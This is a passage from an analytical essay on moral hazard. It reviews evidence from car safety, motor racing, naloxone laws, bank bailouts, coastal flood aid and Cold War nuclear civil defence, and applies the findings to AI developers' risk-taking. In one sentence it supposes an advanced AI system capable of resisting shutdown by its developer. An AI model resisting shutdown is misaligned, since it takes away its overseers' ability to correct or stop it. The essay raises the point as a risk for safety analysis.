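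Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used the introduction of a major NASCAR rule that protected drivers as a natural experiment. Accidents on the track increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the rule did not protect.

In *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, Potter (2011) found a much larger offset in Formula One. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which implies an offset of about 100 percent. Drivers' estimated response was stronger when Potter considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. Better recovery from an AI disaster would similarly reduce the harm once the disaster had happened. But this evidence comes from a small group of elite drivers in one decade, when other changes in the sport could also have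 affected how they raced.

### Naloxone

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. It doesn't make an overdose less likely, so it is closer to a recovery measure than better brakes are. In *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared American states that had passed laws at different times to make the drug easier to get. After the laws passed, opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose, and deaths did not fall. An earlier version from 2018 reported a 14 percent rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest.

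If naloxone would otherwise have saved lives, finding no change in deaths implies that about 100 percent of that benefit was offset. But as Doleac and Mukherjee recognise, someone who survives one overdose can have another, which adds to hospital visits and later deaths even if nobody takes more risk. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was also spreading unevenly across the country at the time, so a rise in deaths in one region may have had little to do with naloxone.

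Other researchers reached different results. In *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2017), Rees, Sabia and colleagues found 9 to 11 percent fewer opioid deaths after states passed naloxone laws, and no rise in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Abouk, Pacula and Powell separated strong laws from weak ones in *Association Between State Laws Facilitating Pharmacy Distribution of Naloxone and Risk of Fatal Overdose* (2019). Where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, deaths were about a third lower within a few years, while weaker laws had no clear benefit. Researchers who combine both kinds of law could therefore conclude that users offset naloxone's benefits by taking more risk, when the weaker laws had just put little naloxone in people's hands.

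### Banks that expect a rescue

Unlike a seat belt, car insurance passes some of the cost of an accident to others. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found that wider insurance coverage increased road deaths in the United States between 1970 and 1998. Partial relief from the financial loss seems to have made some insured drivers less careful, even though they could still die in a crash.

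Bank rescues offer a more direct test of what firms do when they expect help. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) studied German banks from 1995 to 2006. Regional politics affected which troubled banks received help, so the study used political conditions to estimate each bank's expectation of rescue. Raising that expectation by two standard deviations increased a bank's probability of serious distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

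That is 42 percent more distress. Whether society still gains from rescues depends on how much damage they prevent. If rescues reduced the damage from each case of distress by 30 percent, the added distress would offset about 100 percent of that benefit. The study's main weakness is its assumption that politics affects a bank's risk only through the expected rescue. Local politicians might also press banks to lend to struggling firms, which would make the banks riskier whether or not they expected a rescue.

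Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied German savings banks after European authorities forced Germany to end their public guarantees. The banks responded by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. Because the change came from outside, the banks are unlikely to have decided to lend more safely before they stopped expecting a rescue. However, the banks' creditors had also lost their protection and had more reason to demand caution, so the banks' managers may have been responding to them. Investors in AI companies could also demand more caution if they stopped expecting governments to cover the companies' losses.

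Guarantees can also prevent disasters, because depositors who know their money is safe have no reason to join a run on a bank. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, nevertheless found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely across 61 countries, especially where regulation and other institutions were weak. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu (2014), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, found that generous deposit insurance was associated with riskier banks before the 2008 financial crisis but safer ones during it. Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries may introduce deposit insurance when their banks are already in trouble.

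### Building where floods are likely

In 1982 the United States Congress withdrew federal flood insurance, most disaster aid and infrastructure funding from certain undeveloped stretches of coast. Owners could still build there at their own expense. *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (Druckenmiller and colleagues, 2024) compared these places with similar coastline that kept federal support. Building density was 83 percent lower where support had ended.

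This is one of the largest responses in any of these studies, but expected rescue may explain only part of it. The law also removed money for roads and sewers, which people want whether or not they fear floods. Some building also moved to neighbouring areas, so total building fell by less than the figure. We can't calculate an offset from these numbers, because insurance and aid pay for flood damage without preventing it.

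Disaster aid can also lead people to protect themselves less. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?*, found that households bought less flood insurance after their area received federal disaster grants.

Levees prevent floods, but they can also attract people to land that will flood if the levees fail. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, describes the levee project that Congress approved for New Orleans after a hurricane in 1965. Its planners expected 79 percent of the benefits to come from new development on the protected land. The new development also meant that more people stood to lose their homes when the levees failed in 2005. The case can't show how many of them would have settled on other low-lying land without the project.

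### How large is the effect?

The table gives rough offsets where the studies allow a calculation.

| Case | Measured response | Rough offset | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US car-safety rules (Peltzman) | No fall in total deaths | About 100% | Unstable estimates |
| Seat belt laws (Cohen and Einav) | No clear rise in deaths outside cars | About 0%, and at most about 20% | Counts only harm to people outside cars |
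| Airbags (Winston and colleagues) | No significant fall in injuries | 0% or 50%, depending on the forecast | Very few injury accidents |
| NASCAR (Sobel and Nesbit) | 2% more recklessness for 10% more safety | About 18% | Unusual drivers and rewards |
| Formula One (Potter) | Casualties unchanged | About 100% | One decade of a small sport |
| Naloxone laws (Doleac and Mukherjee) | Deaths did not fall | About 100% | Other studies find fewer deaths |
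| Bank rescues (Dam and Koetter) | Distress rises from 6.6% to 9.4% | Below 100% if rescues prevent more than 30% of the damage | Politics may affect lending directly |
| Coastal building (Druckenmiller and colleagues) | 83% less dense without federal support | Cannot be calculated | Support included infrastructure |

The best evidence from ordinary roads suggests that drivers offset only a small part of a safety measure's benefit by taking more risk. Estimates of an offset near 100 percent come from studies that other researchers dispute or from one decade of motor racing. Protective measures therefore usually leave people safer overall, though banking and coastal development show that a promise of rescue can change behaviour a great deal.

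Several conditions seem to strengthen the effect of protection on risk-taking. Racing drivers gain far more than commuters from a little extra speed, and they know exactly what protects them, whereas many car owners may never think about their airbags. Banks and coastal builders can pass much of their loss to taxpayers. All of these groups have some freedom to change how much risk they take, although a closely supervised bank has less than a builder on unregulated land. The cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributes, but the racing studies suggest that people can take more risk even when they would bear much of the injury themselves.

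AI developers resemble racing drivers and banks more than commuters. They compete for large rewards, and most of the people they put at risk don't work for them. A government promise to rescue AI companies would make them even more like banks. But protection against an AI catastrophe is much less visible than a racing harness, and developers who are already moving as fast as they can can't speed up in response.

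### Accidents that teach and catastrophes that don't

Drivers can correct their mistakes because they constantly see how dangerous the roads are. Building Speed reports that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, car insurance claims were 40 percent lower for the first six weeks, presumably because drivers were nervous, and then returned to normal. Someone who trusts antilock brakes too much may skid a few times and slow down. A developer who overestimates humanity's ability to recover from an AI catastrophe gets no such warning, so the mistake could last until the catastrophe happens.

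Recovering from small accidents can also make developers overconfident about large ones. A company that has shut down several misbehaving AI systems may conclude that it could shut down any system, including one capable enough to resist. For many kinds of disaster, past losses are a poor guide to the worst case because the next disaster may be many times worse than any before it. Hurricane Hugo, which struck South Carolina in 1989, was the first American natural disaster to cause more than $1 billion in insured losses. According to the Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters*, it no longer ranks among the ten costliest, and eight of those ten have struck since 2000.

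People who have seen a disaster are gradually replaced by people who have not. Dale Earnhardt, NASCAR's biggest star, died in a race in 2001. Building Speed counted only four full-time drivers in the top series in 2015 who had been on the track that day. It warned that the sport was losing its memory of drivers' deaths, and it described a trend of deliberately crashing into rivals as disturbing because racing can never be completely safe.

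The economist Scott Barrett observes in the Richmond Fed's article that people tend to resist strong precautions before a crisis and accept them afterwards. That habit is harmful but tolerable when survivors can apply what they have learned, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

The road studies also average over millions of drivers, so one reckless driver hardly changes the result. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI. If most of them ignored the prospect of recovery but one took much more risk because of it, the added danger could be large even though the average response was small.

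## Nuclear strategy and the belief that a war could be survived

For four decades of the Cold War, American, Soviet and Chinese leaders chose how much risk of nuclear war to take, while some of their strategists argued that their country could survive such a war and rebuild. This is the closest historical example of how states behave when they think they might recover from a catastrophe they cause. These leaders had no earlier case to learn from, because no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons.

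What a government expects from a war depends partly on its strategic culture, the habits of thought about force that its leaders and soldiers share. Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, argued that Soviet history, institutions and politics had produced a distinct approach to nuclear war, so Soviet leaders might ignore limits that American planners expected both sides to respect. The Hudson Institute (1981) later compared American and Soviet strategic culture for the Pentagon. But Snyder also warned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that deep beliefs can change, and that the pressures of a crisis might matter as much as doctrine. Judging what leaders believed about survival therefore requires looking at what they did as well as what they wrote.

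### American plans for recovery

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, became the best-known advocate of planning for life after a nuclear war. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) accepted that an all-out war would be an unprecedented catastrophe but called it a "limited" one, with the limits depending on what a country did beforehand. He thought that for at least the next 10 or 15 years, feasible military and civil defences could come close to preserving "a reasonable semblance of our prewar society". In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, his possible outcomes ranged from 2 million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. Kahn wrote long before scientists described nuclear winter, and he treated recovery mainly as a question of how long it would take.

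Other RAND researchers were also fairly optimistic. The economist Jack Hirshleifer expected a period of hardship, but concluded in *Economic Recovery* (1965) that history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery.

RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) argued that protecting civilians might help the United States survive a nuclear attack and "increase U.S. freedom of action" in peacetime foreign policy. The second reason amounts to recommending what the recovery hypothesis predicts, which is that a country will accept a greater risk of war if it expects to survive one.

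In *Victory is Possible*, Gray and Payne (1980) went further and made recovery a condition of winning. They proposed that the United States plan to defeat the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*). They reasoned that nobody would believe a president who threatened a nuclear strike that would ruin the president's own country. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, took the opposite view and warned that a war could kill more than 100 million people in each of the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Protracted Nuclear War*).

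American governments never spent as if they agreed with Kahn. In a televised address on 25 July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, President Kennedy urged Americans to build and stock fallout shelters (Wende Museum, 2026). Spending on civil defence reached almost $750 million in 1962 (in 1983 dollars), according to the Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), which argued for a larger programme. But Congress refused to fund most of Kennedy's plan, and officials marked or stocked only half of the shelter spaces. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, spending fell by 60 percent, and by the late 1970s it was below $100 million a year.

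President Carter tried to revive the programme in 1978 with a seven-year plan costing $2 billion. Its main idea was crisis relocation, which meant moving people out of cities when war seemed likely. President Reagan kept the idea and asked for $4.2 billion over seven years. He requested $917 million for the first three years, 1983 to 1985, and Congress gave him $507 million. The 1985 budget came to about 80 cents per American. Critics at the Cato Institute questioned whether relocation would work and argued that its supporters greatly understated what a nuclear war would do to society.

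Kahn, Gray and Payne thought that the right preparations could make a war survivable, but judging by the budgets, few members of Congress shared that confidence or wanted to pay for the preparations. So no American president ever had the protected population that the strategists' arguments required.

### Does a shelter deter war or make it thinkable?

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, described the debate over civil defence. Supporters argued that civil defence strengthened deterrence, because an enemy would find American threats to retaliate more credible and would gain less from a war. Opponents argued that it would lead people to see nuclear war as "survivable" instead of "unthinkable", and so make war more likely.

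Both sides expected a protected country to be more willing to fight, but they disagreed about whether this would make its enemies back down.

A small calculation shows how either side could be right. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), explain the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of how nuclear powers compete. Neither can credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy both, but each can take steps that might start one by accident. The country that can tolerate less risk gives way. Suppose that, compared with giving way, a country gains V if its rival gives way and loses L if there is a war. It should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below

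V / (V + L)

If V is 10 and L is 90, it will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent. If shelters halve L to 45, it will tolerate up to 18 percent.

If only the United States has shelters, the Soviet Union gives way at a 10 percent risk, and the United States wins without having to take the extra risk it would tolerate. This is the supporters' argument. If both countries have shelters, the risk can reach 18 percent before either gives way. Each country's expected loss is then 8.2, compared with 9 before anyone built shelters and 4.5 if the risk had stayed at 10 percent, so the added risk offsets 82 percent of the shelters' benefit. A neighbouring country without shelters, which would still lose 90, sees its expected loss rise from 9 to 16.

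This calculation leaves out the fear of surprise attack. Mutual assured destruction is the doctrine that each side's ability to destroy the other keeps the peace. According to the Heritage Foundation, believers in this doctrine saw protecting civilians as a sign that a country was preparing to strike first. In a crisis, its rival might then attack before the preparations were complete. The Heritage Foundation replied that the real danger was unequal protection, which might persuade the Soviet Union that it could attack and survive the response. It argued that similar programmes on both sides would make war less likely.

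Evacuation posed the same problem more acutely. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Soviet leaders might hesitate to evacuate their cities because doing so could itself increase the risk of an American attack. A plan that protects people only after a visible warning gives leaders little confidence when they decide whether to start a crisis. Food reserves and hardened power grids are always in place, so they don't discourage leaders from taking risks in this way.

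Opponents also worried about civil defence's effect on the public. Oakes (1993), in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, describes American officials in the 1950s using civil defence to prepare people mentally for nuclear war, so that they would tolerate the risks of deterrence. This doesn't seem to have worked well, as Heibel, in *Unintended Protection Factor*, finds that the shelter programme made Americans acutely aware of radioactive fallout and more sceptical of their government's policies. That looks like the reverse of moral hazard, because a protective measure made people more aware of the danger. People could still want protection without feeling safe. In a 1982 Gallup poll that the Heritage Foundation cites, two-thirds of Americans wanted an evacuation plan.

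### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union did much more to protect its people than the United States. A 1970 Soviet textbook, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, called civil defence "a factor of strategic importance" and said its success would largely determine whether the country remained viable in a war. Western analysts such as Richard Pipes and Leon Gouré concluded that by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had adopted a doctrine of fighting and winning a nuclear war. Friel pointed out, in a paper written during the Cold War, that even on this reading the Soviet Union intended to survive and recover quickly if a general war broke out, and wasn't necessarily planning to attack.

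The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) counted more than 100,000 full-time civil defence staff in the Soviet Union. Copying the main parts of the Soviet programme would have cost the United States about $2 billion a year, at least 20 times what it was spending on civil defence. Even so, those parts made up less than 1 percent of the Soviet defence budget.

American agencies estimated what this effort would achieve if the United States retaliated with 2,200 weapons aimed at economic targets. The National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977) gives these figures:

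| Time to prepare | Soviet deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| More than 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

A week's warning would thus cut deaths by at least 80 percent, mostly through evacuation. If Soviet leaders had trusted such figures, they might have seen a nuclear war as no deadlier than the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people. But the CIA's analysts counted only casualties from the explosions and early fallout in the first month. They did not assess whether the Soviet Union could recover in the long run, and they expected massive damage to industry whatever the government did. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was even more doubtful. According to the Office of Technology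 Assessment, the agency concluded in December 1978 that Soviet civil defence could do little against a major attack.

Soviet leaders had much better protection than ordinary citizens. Blast shelters had room for virtually all of about 110,000 officials, but for only 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers. The CIA thought a large share of the leadership would probably survive even in the worst case, with more than 100 million casualties. This is close to private recoverability, but the survivors would have had a ruined country to govern, and American weapons could destroy any of the fixed shelters the CIA had identified.

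Soviet civil defence is a test of whether leaders become reckless when they expect their own country to recover. The CIA's analysts were almost certain that Soviet leaders thought civil defence improved their country's chances of survival. But they did not believe it would "embolden" those leaders to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack, because there were too many uncertainties for the leaders to have confidence in it. A later CIA assessment likewise concluded that the Soviet Union saw its programme as an advantage, but that its decisions in a crisis would depend on many other military and political factors.

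Someone may expect a safeguard to help on average and still be unwilling to risk a country's survival on it. The models of single and racing developers leave out this reluctance because they assume that developers care only about the average loss. An AI developer who thinks humanity would probably recover, but has no confidence in that estimate, may therefore take less extra risk than the models predict.

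The historian Edward Geist later studied the programme using Soviet archives. For the years up to 1962, he found a serious effort. On his blog, Sovietologist (2012), he reports that the government's highest executive body ordered shelters to be built and that they took up most of the civil defence budget. But the shelters were too few and too weak to protect the population from an all-out American attack. Geist finds that after the mid-1970s, Soviet leaders did not see civil defence as an advantage they could use and became steadily more sceptical of it. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 hastened the change, and the Soviet Union turned the programme into an organisation for peacetime emergencies.

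His findings support the CIA's judgement over the fears of American hawks, though some Soviet documents remain secret. They also show how beliefs about a rival's beliefs can matter. At a 1976 U.S. congressional hearing, the opening speaker mentioned growing rumours of a "civil defense gap". The National Security Council memo predicted that the intelligence findings would be useful to "those alarmed about Soviet capabilities" and lead to demands for an American programme, even though the agencies had concluded that civil defence would not make Moscow bolder. Carter's plan followed a year later. AI companies could similarly speed up because they think a competitor is unafraid of disaster, even if they are wrong.

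### Mao on losing half of humanity

Mao Zedong made the most notorious statement about surviving a nuclear war at a conference of communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957. According to the unedited Russian record, translated by Sergey Radchenko, Mao (1957) guessed that a war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people and added that this was probably too low. He called the prospect "very scary" but said that "it would not be that bad even if it were a half". He said imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would grow back in fifty or a hundred years. He had argued the point with Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, who was more pessimistic.

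Kahn hoped that survivors could regain most of what they had lost, but Mao's words, taken literally, meant that the world would end up politically better than before. A leader who really believed this would have much less reason to avoid a war.

Mao toned the passage down when he edited the speech. In the edited version, he says half of humanity might die "if the worst came to the worst", but adds that China desires peace and that he does not expect a war. He also refers to Nehru only as a foreign statesman, without naming him. The unedited version is probably closer to what the audience heard, but it records an interpreter's Russian, so the exact words "not that bad" are not very reliable. Michael Schoenhals's annotated English translation, *Mao Zedong* (1986), covers all three speeches that Mao gave at the conference.

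Both versions contain good reasons not to take Mao literally. He told the conference that the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace, after which nobody would dare to fight them. He also said that China had only hand grenades while the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb. A country without nuclear weapons has a strong motive to seem unafraid of them, because threats work only on people who fear them. Mao also spent most of the speech trying to persuade other communists that the United States was weaker than it looked.

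Mao may also have thought a nuclear war was unlikely. In February 1958 he told the Soviet ambassador that he considered a ban on hydrogen weapons very likely because capitalist countries were afraid of nuclear war, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conversation of Mao Zedong with Soviet Ambassador Pavel Yudin (Excerpt)* (1958). He added that the communist countries had larger conventional armies. If he expected the other side's fear to prevent a war, he could have talked calmly about its consequences without having accepted them.

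### What leaders did in crises

Mao's conduct in the Taiwan Strait fits the recovery hypothesis better than any other case. In August 1958, nine months after the Moscow speech, his forces began shelling Jinmen, an island just off the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. China had no nuclear weapons, and commanders in the United States, Taiwan's ally, had plans to use theirs if the fighting spread. But Mao ordered his gunners not to fire on American ships, even those escorting Nationalist supply convoys, and he scaled the shelling down in October. He was willing to risk a war with the United States but tried to avoid one, which would be strange if he had thought such a war "not that bad".

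By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, though far fewer than the Soviet Union. In March that year, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. After further clashes and Soviet hints of an attack on China's nuclear sites, the Chinese premier met his Soviet counterpart in September to calm the dispute. In October most of China's leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack. The government also had city dwellers dig huge networks of shelter tunnels. Most of the digging came after the fighting started, out of fear of how it might end, so the shelters did not give China the confidence to start it.

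The same order of events appears in Berlin. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said in January 1960 that his country's great size would help it survive a nuclear war and that the West would suffer far more. He set deadlines in 1958 and 1961 for Western powers to accept new terms in Berlin, and let both pass. Kennedy urged Americans to build shelters only after the second deadline created a crisis. He wanted the shelters partly to show the Soviet Union that he was serious. When East Germany built a wall through the city that August, he accepted it. A statistical comparison of shelter spending and the danger of war would show the two rising together, even if shelters had no effect on anyone's willingness to fight.

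In the Cuban missile crisis, neither side could protect its population. Geist found Soviet shelters inadequate, and the American shelter programme was only a year old. Kennedy asked officials what they could do for cities within range of the missiles before an invasion of Cuba, and learned that they could do little at short notice. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American radar gave false warnings of missiles. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, and Pauly and McDermott conclude that he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk.

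Two American advantages could explain Kennedy's greater tolerance for risk, and the crisis alone can't show which mattered more. The United States had many more nuclear weapons that could reach its enemy's territory and could expect less damage from a war, which would fit the recovery hypothesis. It also had stronger conventional forces around Cuba, which improved its chances of getting its way without a nuclear war.

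Fidel Castro was the leader most willing to see nuclear weapons used. He urged Khrushchev to strike first if American troops invaded Cuba, and later said he had expected Cuba to be totally destroyed. He was willing out of conviction and because he felt an invasion would be the end anyway, not because he hoped to recover.

In *The Nuclear Seduction*, Schwartz and Derber (1989) reviewed crises across the Cold War and reached a similar conclusion about American and Soviet leaders. The leaders seem to have understood that a nuclear war would probably devastate both societies, yet they risked one several times to achieve political goals. Schwartz and Derber also judge that the United States was generally more reckless than the Soviet Union. The book is polemical, and other historians would rank the two countries differently. But if Schwartz and Derber are right, the United States took greater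 risks even though its civil defence programme was much smaller.

Leaders therefore didn't need to expect recovery in order to take risks. Expecting it could still have mattered, since Kennedy or Khrushchev might have taken more risk with better shelters. But their behavior suggests that political stakes drove most of the variation in risk-taking, and that researchers studying AI developers could easily mistake the effect of rivalry for an effect of optimism about recovery.

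### Belief, bluff and bureaucratic interest

We would expect a leader who sincerely believes he would survive a nuclear war to say so in private as well as in public, and to spend money on surviving. Soviet leaders partly fit this description. They built real shelters for decades, so their programme was more than propaganda. But the shelters could hold most officials and only a minority of city dwellers, little industry was moved out of danger, and the leaders grew more doubtful in private over time. They seem to have believed that preparation would save some lives, a weaker belief than American hawks attributed to them.

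Politicians could also have domestic political reasons for what they said publicly about survival. In March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, then the Soviet premier, said that a new world war would mean the end of civilization. His rivals, including Khrushchev, attacked the remark as defeatist, and Malenkov soon said instead that only capitalism would perish. Once in power, Khrushchev himself stressed how destructive nuclear war would be. A Soviet politician in 1954 had to profess belief in recovery to keep office, so such statements are very weak evidence of what anyone expected.

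Organisations had their own reasons to promote civil defence or withhold resources from it. Geist (2014), in *Armageddon Insurance*, argues that both superpowers shaped their programmes around domestic politics, sometimes directly contradicting their declared strategy, as institutions fought for their own narrow interests. The CIA's figures fit this account. About three-quarters of the estimated American cost of copying the Soviet programme would have gone on staff. The Soviet programme was said to involve 16 million people, but many made only a token effort, and factory managers and some ministries resented giving up resources for it. Civil defence officers had careers to protect, regardless of whether any of the country's leaders expected it to recover.

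According to a review in the journal Strategic Visions, Geist argues in his 2019 book on civil defence that the American and Soviet governments were willing to risk annihilation but made few concerted efforts to survive it. He also finds little historical evidence for the strategic arguments against civil defence, including the claim that it would make war more likely. However, neither country built a programme that its own officials considered adequate, so nobody knows what leaders would have done with shelters that worked.

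## What happened when the expected damage of nuclear war changed

To see whether leaders' beliefs about survival affect the risks they take, we need cases in which those beliefs changed for an outside reason. In 1983 scientists announced that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and cause a worldwide famine, which made nuclear war look much less survivable. Missile defence has the opposite effect, because a country that can shoot down incoming missiles expects to lose less in a war. If belief in recovery encourages risk-taking, leaders should have become more cautious after 1983, and they should become bolder when they have missile defence.

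### The discovery of nuclear winter

The American scientists Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan modelled a 5,000-megaton nuclear war. They found that smoke from burning cities would block more than 95 percent of normal sunlight across much of the northern hemisphere for more than a week, and that temperatures on land would stay below freezing for about three months. Later models that included the warmth of the oceans predicted milder cooling, but even that could destroy harvests and starve people in countries that took no part in the war.

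Carl Sagan thought that somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, a small fraction of what the superpowers owned, could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. If he was right, no country could win by striking first, because even an attack that destroyed every enemy missile could ruin the attacker's own food supply.

The earlier model of a nuclear crisis predicts that countries will accept much less risk of war if they expect war to be more damaging. In that model, a country with 10 to gain and 90 to lose tolerates a 10 percent risk of war. If both countries learn that a war would be ten times as bad, they tolerate only 10 / (10 + 900), or 1.1 percent. The expected loss rises only from 9 to 9.9, because both countries give way much sooner.

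### Gorbachev's testimony and the CIA's prediction

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985, is the best witness for the view that the prospect of nuclear winter changed policy. He told Salon (2000) that knowing about it "was a great stimulus to us". The historian Vladislav Zubok, in Boston Review, quotes a 1994 interview in which Gorbachev said he already knew the nuclear winter report when he took control of the Soviet arsenal. He also recalled a drill in which he refused to order a retaliatory strike, saying he would not press the button even for training.

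But his accounts differ. The Salon interviewer had asked about nuclear weapons and the environment together, which invited an answer about climate models. When Mohr and Schepp (2015), in *If you don't get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later*, asked why he had pursued disarmament, he did not mention nuclear winter. He cited missiles moving closer to their targets, stalled negotiations, the cost of the arms race and the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which he said had shown Soviet leaders what a nuclear war would do. He called political and ethical considerations decisive.

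Three months before Gorbachev took office, the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) predicted no change in Soviet nuclear weapons policy "solely as a result of Nuclear Winter research", because the evidence was not yet convincing and Soviet leaders could see no sign that the United States was changing its own plans. Soviet strategy also relied on massive early strikes, which would be suicidal if the theory was right, so CIA analysts thought Soviet officials would demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet.

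Soviet scientists publicly described nuclear winter as certain and severe but privately admitted large uncertainties. Their main model assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, compared with 100 to 300 million in the American study. CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet government was mainly using the research to persuade Western scientists, and through them Western politicians, to support arms cuts. Soviet statements about nuclear winter are therefore weak evidence of what Soviet leaders believed.

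Gorbachev and the analysts could both be right. He signed treaties eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and cutting long-range weapons in 1991, but the analysts had ruled out only a change caused by nuclear winter alone. They also said they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought, and the leadership they were writing about was soon replaced. Zubok stresses Gorbachev's wish to reform the Soviet economy, which he could not do while trying to match every American weapon.

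The timing suggests that the science alone was not enough to change Soviet policy. Yevgeny Velikhov, the main promoter of Soviet research on nuclear winter, said he had briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff by 1984. They did not change course, whereas Gorbachev did after hearing much the same findings, but he also had different aims. The findings may have strengthened the resolve of a leader who already wanted to disarm, while having little effect on leaders who did not.

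The CIA's analysts suggested that a large increase in food stockpiles would be a sign that Soviet leaders were taking the theory of nuclear winter seriously. Civil defence planners had prepared for about 30 days of radioactive fallout, but a nuclear winter would require food for about a year. Leon Gouré, a specialist on Soviet civil defence, told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public indication that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet civil defence planning or strategy.

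### Why the United States changed so little

Congress ordered the Pentagon to study what nuclear winter meant for American policy. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985) replied in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* that existing policy was sound. He accepted that the effect could be real but said the evidence was consistent with anything from no lasting change in the climate to months of freezing temperatures. He rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would deter the Soviet Union and so allow the United States to relax. The agency responsible for civil defence thought changing its plans was impractical until scientists knew more.

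Others also used the theory of nuclear winter to support what they already wanted. Sagan argued for very deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, while President Reagan used the theory to justify missile defence. According to NTI's *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (2023), some policymakers found its implications "too difficult to contemplate" and took this as a reason to strengthen deterrence. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) found no definitive evidence that the theory had a significant effect on the arms cuts of the late 1980s. Many historians have dismissed the theory as a political campaign, but others find that it affected the debate over nuclear weapons in both countries.

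A government may also have a strategic reason to hide its fear of nuclear winter. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023) point out in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* that each side gains if its rival worries about nuclear winter and it does not. In the example above, a country that puts the damage from a war at 900 gives way when the risk of war reaches 1.1 percent, while a rival that still puts it at 90 holds out until the risk reaches 10 percent. The worried country loses every confrontation if its rival knows it is worried. Outsiders therefore can't easily distinguish a government that doubts the science from one that believes it but hides its fear.

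War plans are harder to fake than speeches, but they also contain little evidence that governments feared nuclear winter. Scouras and his co-authors found no nuclear state that appeared to have changed its war plans because of it. Governments did adopt smaller warheads and reduce their arsenals, which would mean less smoke in a war, but better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War are more convincing explanations for those changes.

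Leaders may have responded so little because they already thought nuclear war so terrible that a worse one could hardly frighten them more, so the muted response does not prove that they ignore how bad a catastrophe would be. If so, the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a catastrophe came to seem much milder. An AI developer that goes from expecting extinction to expecting a decade of rebuilding might change its plans even though nuclear planners hardly changed theirs. Ingram's survey experiment has the same limitation.

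### What governments make of the science now

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, mostly with models of a war between India and Pakistan. Two American government laboratories have studied a war in which those countries use 100 weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Los Alamos found no nuclear winter in any of its simulations. Lawrence Livermore found that more smoke would rise high into the atmosphere and change the climate more, but that the change would fade sooner than in some earlier studies. The results depend heavily on how much material burns and how high the smoke rises.

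In 2021 Congress ordered a new review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which published its report in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the review covers the atmospheric effects, other than fallout, of wars ranging from small regional exchanges to large ones between major powers. The report emphasizes how much remains uncertain at each step from the first explosions to the effects on people, so it gave governments no single new estimate of damage to act on.

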